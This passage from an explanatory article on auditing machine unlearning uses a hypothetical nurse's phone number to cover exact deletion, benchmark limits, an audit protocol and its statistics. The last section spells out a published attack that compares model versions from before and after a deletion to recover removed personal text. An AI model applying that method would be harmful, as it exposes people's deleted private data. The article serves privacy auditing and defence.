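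Despite these results, some relearning tests can still be informative. The paper cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU cut a model's accuracy on WMDP biology questions to 29.9%. Retraining on five examples from outside the removed set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. The model could hardly have learned so many answers from five examples, so most of that knowledge had probably stayed in the model.

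### Exact deletion from a training log

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) instead describes a system that records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during training, and occasionally saves a copy of the model. To delete a text, the provider goes back to a copy saved before the text was first used and repeats the rest of training, replacing the text with a blank placeholder that has no effect on the parameters.

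Abdullah X tested this on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In each case, the repeated run matched a separate reference run in every bit of the parameters and of the optimizer, the part of the training software that updates them. A regulator could not prove from the final parameters alone that the text had gone, but could check the result by repeating the process with the log, a saved copy and the same hardware and software.

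The main cost is computation. If a text appears at m random points in training, those points divide the run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length. The first point comes after one of them, so the provider has to repeat, on average:

m / (m + 1) of the run

Removing one copy of Jane's profile means repeating half the training run on average. Removing six copies means repeating 86% of it, and a batch of 1,000 deletions means repeating 99.9%. When a random 5% of the training examples had to be removed from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the repeated run took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

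The saved copies take up most of the storage. The log for that model took about 4 megabytes, while one copy of the model and optimizer took 11 gigabytes. The log also includes an identifier for each deleted record, and that identifier could itself be personal data if it contains a name.

The method works only if the provider was already keeping such a log. Abdullah X started from models that other developers had trained, so the repeated runs could not remove anything learned before the log began. The experiments also used a single GPU, while commercial training uses thousands.

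In a test with TOFU, exact deletion barely changed the model's behaviour on the 400 deleted examples. Training may have been too light for the model to learn them well. So comparing a model's answers before and after deletion doesn't prove whether the deletion worked.

### Why the usual benchmarks fit Jane poorly

TOFU contains 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on them, often for several passes, then try to remove some of the authors. They have a complete list of the texts to remove, and retraining a model for comparison takes little compute. Jane's provider has neither advantage, and her details may have appeared only once in training. Other women may share her name, whereas each TOFU author is a separate person with a tidy set of facts. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which uses invented profiles to test image-and-text models, acknowledges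 that such profiles lack the noise and ambiguity of real personal data.

RWKU, a 2024 benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests methods for removing a model's knowledge of real famous people. The test is more realistic because models learned about these people in ordinary training, but that knowledge came from thousands of pages that support one another. Nobody can list all those pages or retrain a large model without them. A method might fail to remove knowledge of a celebrity because so many related facts remain, yet succeed in removing an isolated phone number.

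Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which storing an unlearned model's parameters at lower precision brought back general knowledge. In their own tests with invented personal details, lower precision alone recovered little, but choosing the least likely characters recovered a lot. Good results on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence that Jane's data has been removed.

### A protocol for Jane

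An audit should start with the details that Jane wants removed. Her request contains the address of the newsletter page and her phone number, so the auditor doesn't need her date of birth or home address. WikiMem's list of properties could suggest other facts to test, but Jane would have to reveal more about herself for each one. The phone number is the best choice because it is hard to guess. The auditor can also test "nurse", which appears on the same page but is much easier to guess.

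The auditor generates 999 false numbers with the same area code and length as Jane's, leaving out any that appear in the newsletter, and asks the provider to rank all 1,000 by probability. Jane's number should be equally likely to land at any rank if the model has never seen it. Before seeing any results, the auditor sets ranks 26 to 975 as a pass. This test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and it also catches numbers that gradient ascent has made suspiciously unlikely.

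The provider runs every test on the model before and after unlearning, and on an older model trained before the newsletter went online. It also asks for the switchboard numbers of 50 other clinics, to check that the model hasn't stopped giving out phone numbers altogether. This control needs no data about other private individuals. All the results below are invented.

| Check | Before | After | Older model |
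|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of Jane's number after the newsletter text | 1 | 431 | 618 |
| Her number in answers to 300 prompts | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| "Nurse" in answers to 300 other prompts | 140 | 45 | 42 |
| Correct switchboard numbers, out of 50 | 30 | 29 | 27 |
| Rank of Jane's number after brief retraining | 1 | 4 | 547 |

The last row shows that the removal failed, although the first four suggest that it worked. In those four, the unlearned model no longer favours Jane's number, still knows the other clinics' numbers, and answers "nurse" about as often as the older model. For the last row, the provider fine-tuned each model on 50 invented clinic profiles that contained neither Jane's name nor any of the 1,000 numbers. Her number then rose to fourth place in the unlearned model, a rank it would reach by chance only 0.4% of the time, but stayed at an ordinary rank in the older one.

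The false numbers partly make up for the lack of a properly retrained model. No similar substitute exists for "nurse", because a model trained without the newsletter would still assign higher probabilities to some jobs than to others. The result for "nurse" therefore depends on how well the older model matches the audited one.

The zero in the second row also needs a limit. The earlier calculation for 256 failed queries works the same way for 300:

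p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the hit rate is below about 1%. This limit applies only to prompts of the same kind, with the same sampling settings. If all 300 were English questions that gave only Jane's name, the result sets no limit for questions in German or for prompts that quote the newsletter. If the 300 were split equally among six kinds of prompt, 50 of each, the limit for any one kind would be 5.8%.

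The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor writes 30 questions and asks each one ten times. If some wordings always work and others never do, the ten repeats add nothing, and the limit for a new wording is 9.5%.

The number of hits before unlearning also matters. A fall from 24 hits to none is clear evidence of a change. A fall from three to none is weaker evidence, because even if the model hadn't changed, all three hits would have been in the first set of 300 by chance about 12% of the time.

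The provider should repeat the tests whenever it fine-tunes or compresses the model, trains a new one, or adds search or memory. New training data might include another copy of the newsletter, and harmless training can bring out hidden details, as the trivia questions did with the Enron addresses. Xu and colleagues call lasting removal "persistence" and warn that tests on one version of a model can't establish it. Jane could keep her number and supply it again for each retest, so the provider doesn't have to store it. With 20 independent retests, the 5% rule would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time, so the auditor should repeat a failed test with new false numbers before concluding that her number has returned.

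### Facts that other pages still reveal

A model can still give Jane's number after the provider has completely removed the newsletter's influence. Suppose the clinic's website gives the night nurse's extension as 12, and a page of race results lists "Jane Doe, night nurse" with the clinic's name. A model retrained without the newsletter could combine the two pages. Jane's number would then rank first in the test above, even though the deletion had worked.

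Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate these aims in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for also removing the wider knowledge the examples came from. *Position* (2026) instead reserves "machine unlearning" for deletion measured against a model retrained without the data, and recommends testing for abilities that a model can derive from the removed data. Whichever terms they use, Jane and the provider need to agree on whether her request is to remove the newsletter's influence or to stop the model from revealing her number.

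The auditor can ask the model separately where Jane works, what she does there, and which extension the night nurse has. If a model trained without the newsletter also combines the answers, further work on removing the newsletter won't help. The provider could remove the race results too, but removing the clinic's page might stop the model from giving patients a useful phone number. Blocking the combination of Jane's name and that number might be a better response to her request, even though that is suppression rather than removal.

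### What two versions of a model reveal

Removing Jane's data can also draw attention to it. Someone who has copies of the model from before and after the deletion can look for the texts whose probabilities fell most. If the newsletter profile stands out, they may conclude that Jane asked for its removal.

They may also be able to recover what was removed. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) show that this can work even after exact unlearning. For each possible next token, their attack calculates:

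log q = log p(after) + w × [log p(before) − log p(after)]

Here w controls how much the attack exaggerates the difference between the models. Suppose the older model gives "3" a probability of 0.35 and "7" a probability of 0.30 as the next digit of Jane's number. After the deletion, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.10. With w set to 2, the score q is p(before)² / p(after), which is 0.34 for "3" and 0.90 for "7". The attacker therefore picks "7", even though both models give "3" a higher probability.

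Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on several datasets, then fine-tuned the original models again with a tenth of the data removed. They gave the attack the first half of each removed text and checked whether it could reproduce the second half exactly. On news articles, the success rate for Phi-1.5 rose from 10.1% with the older model alone to 22.4% with both versions. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. With the newer models alone, it was about 1% or less.

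Withdrawing the old version helps only if nobody has kept a copy of it or saved its probabilities. Handling many deletion requests together may not hide Jane among other people, because the attack worked about as well whatever share of the data the researchers removed. Their two versions differed only in the removed data and the randomness of training, but a commercial provider usually changes much more between releases, which could make the effect of one deletion harder to find.
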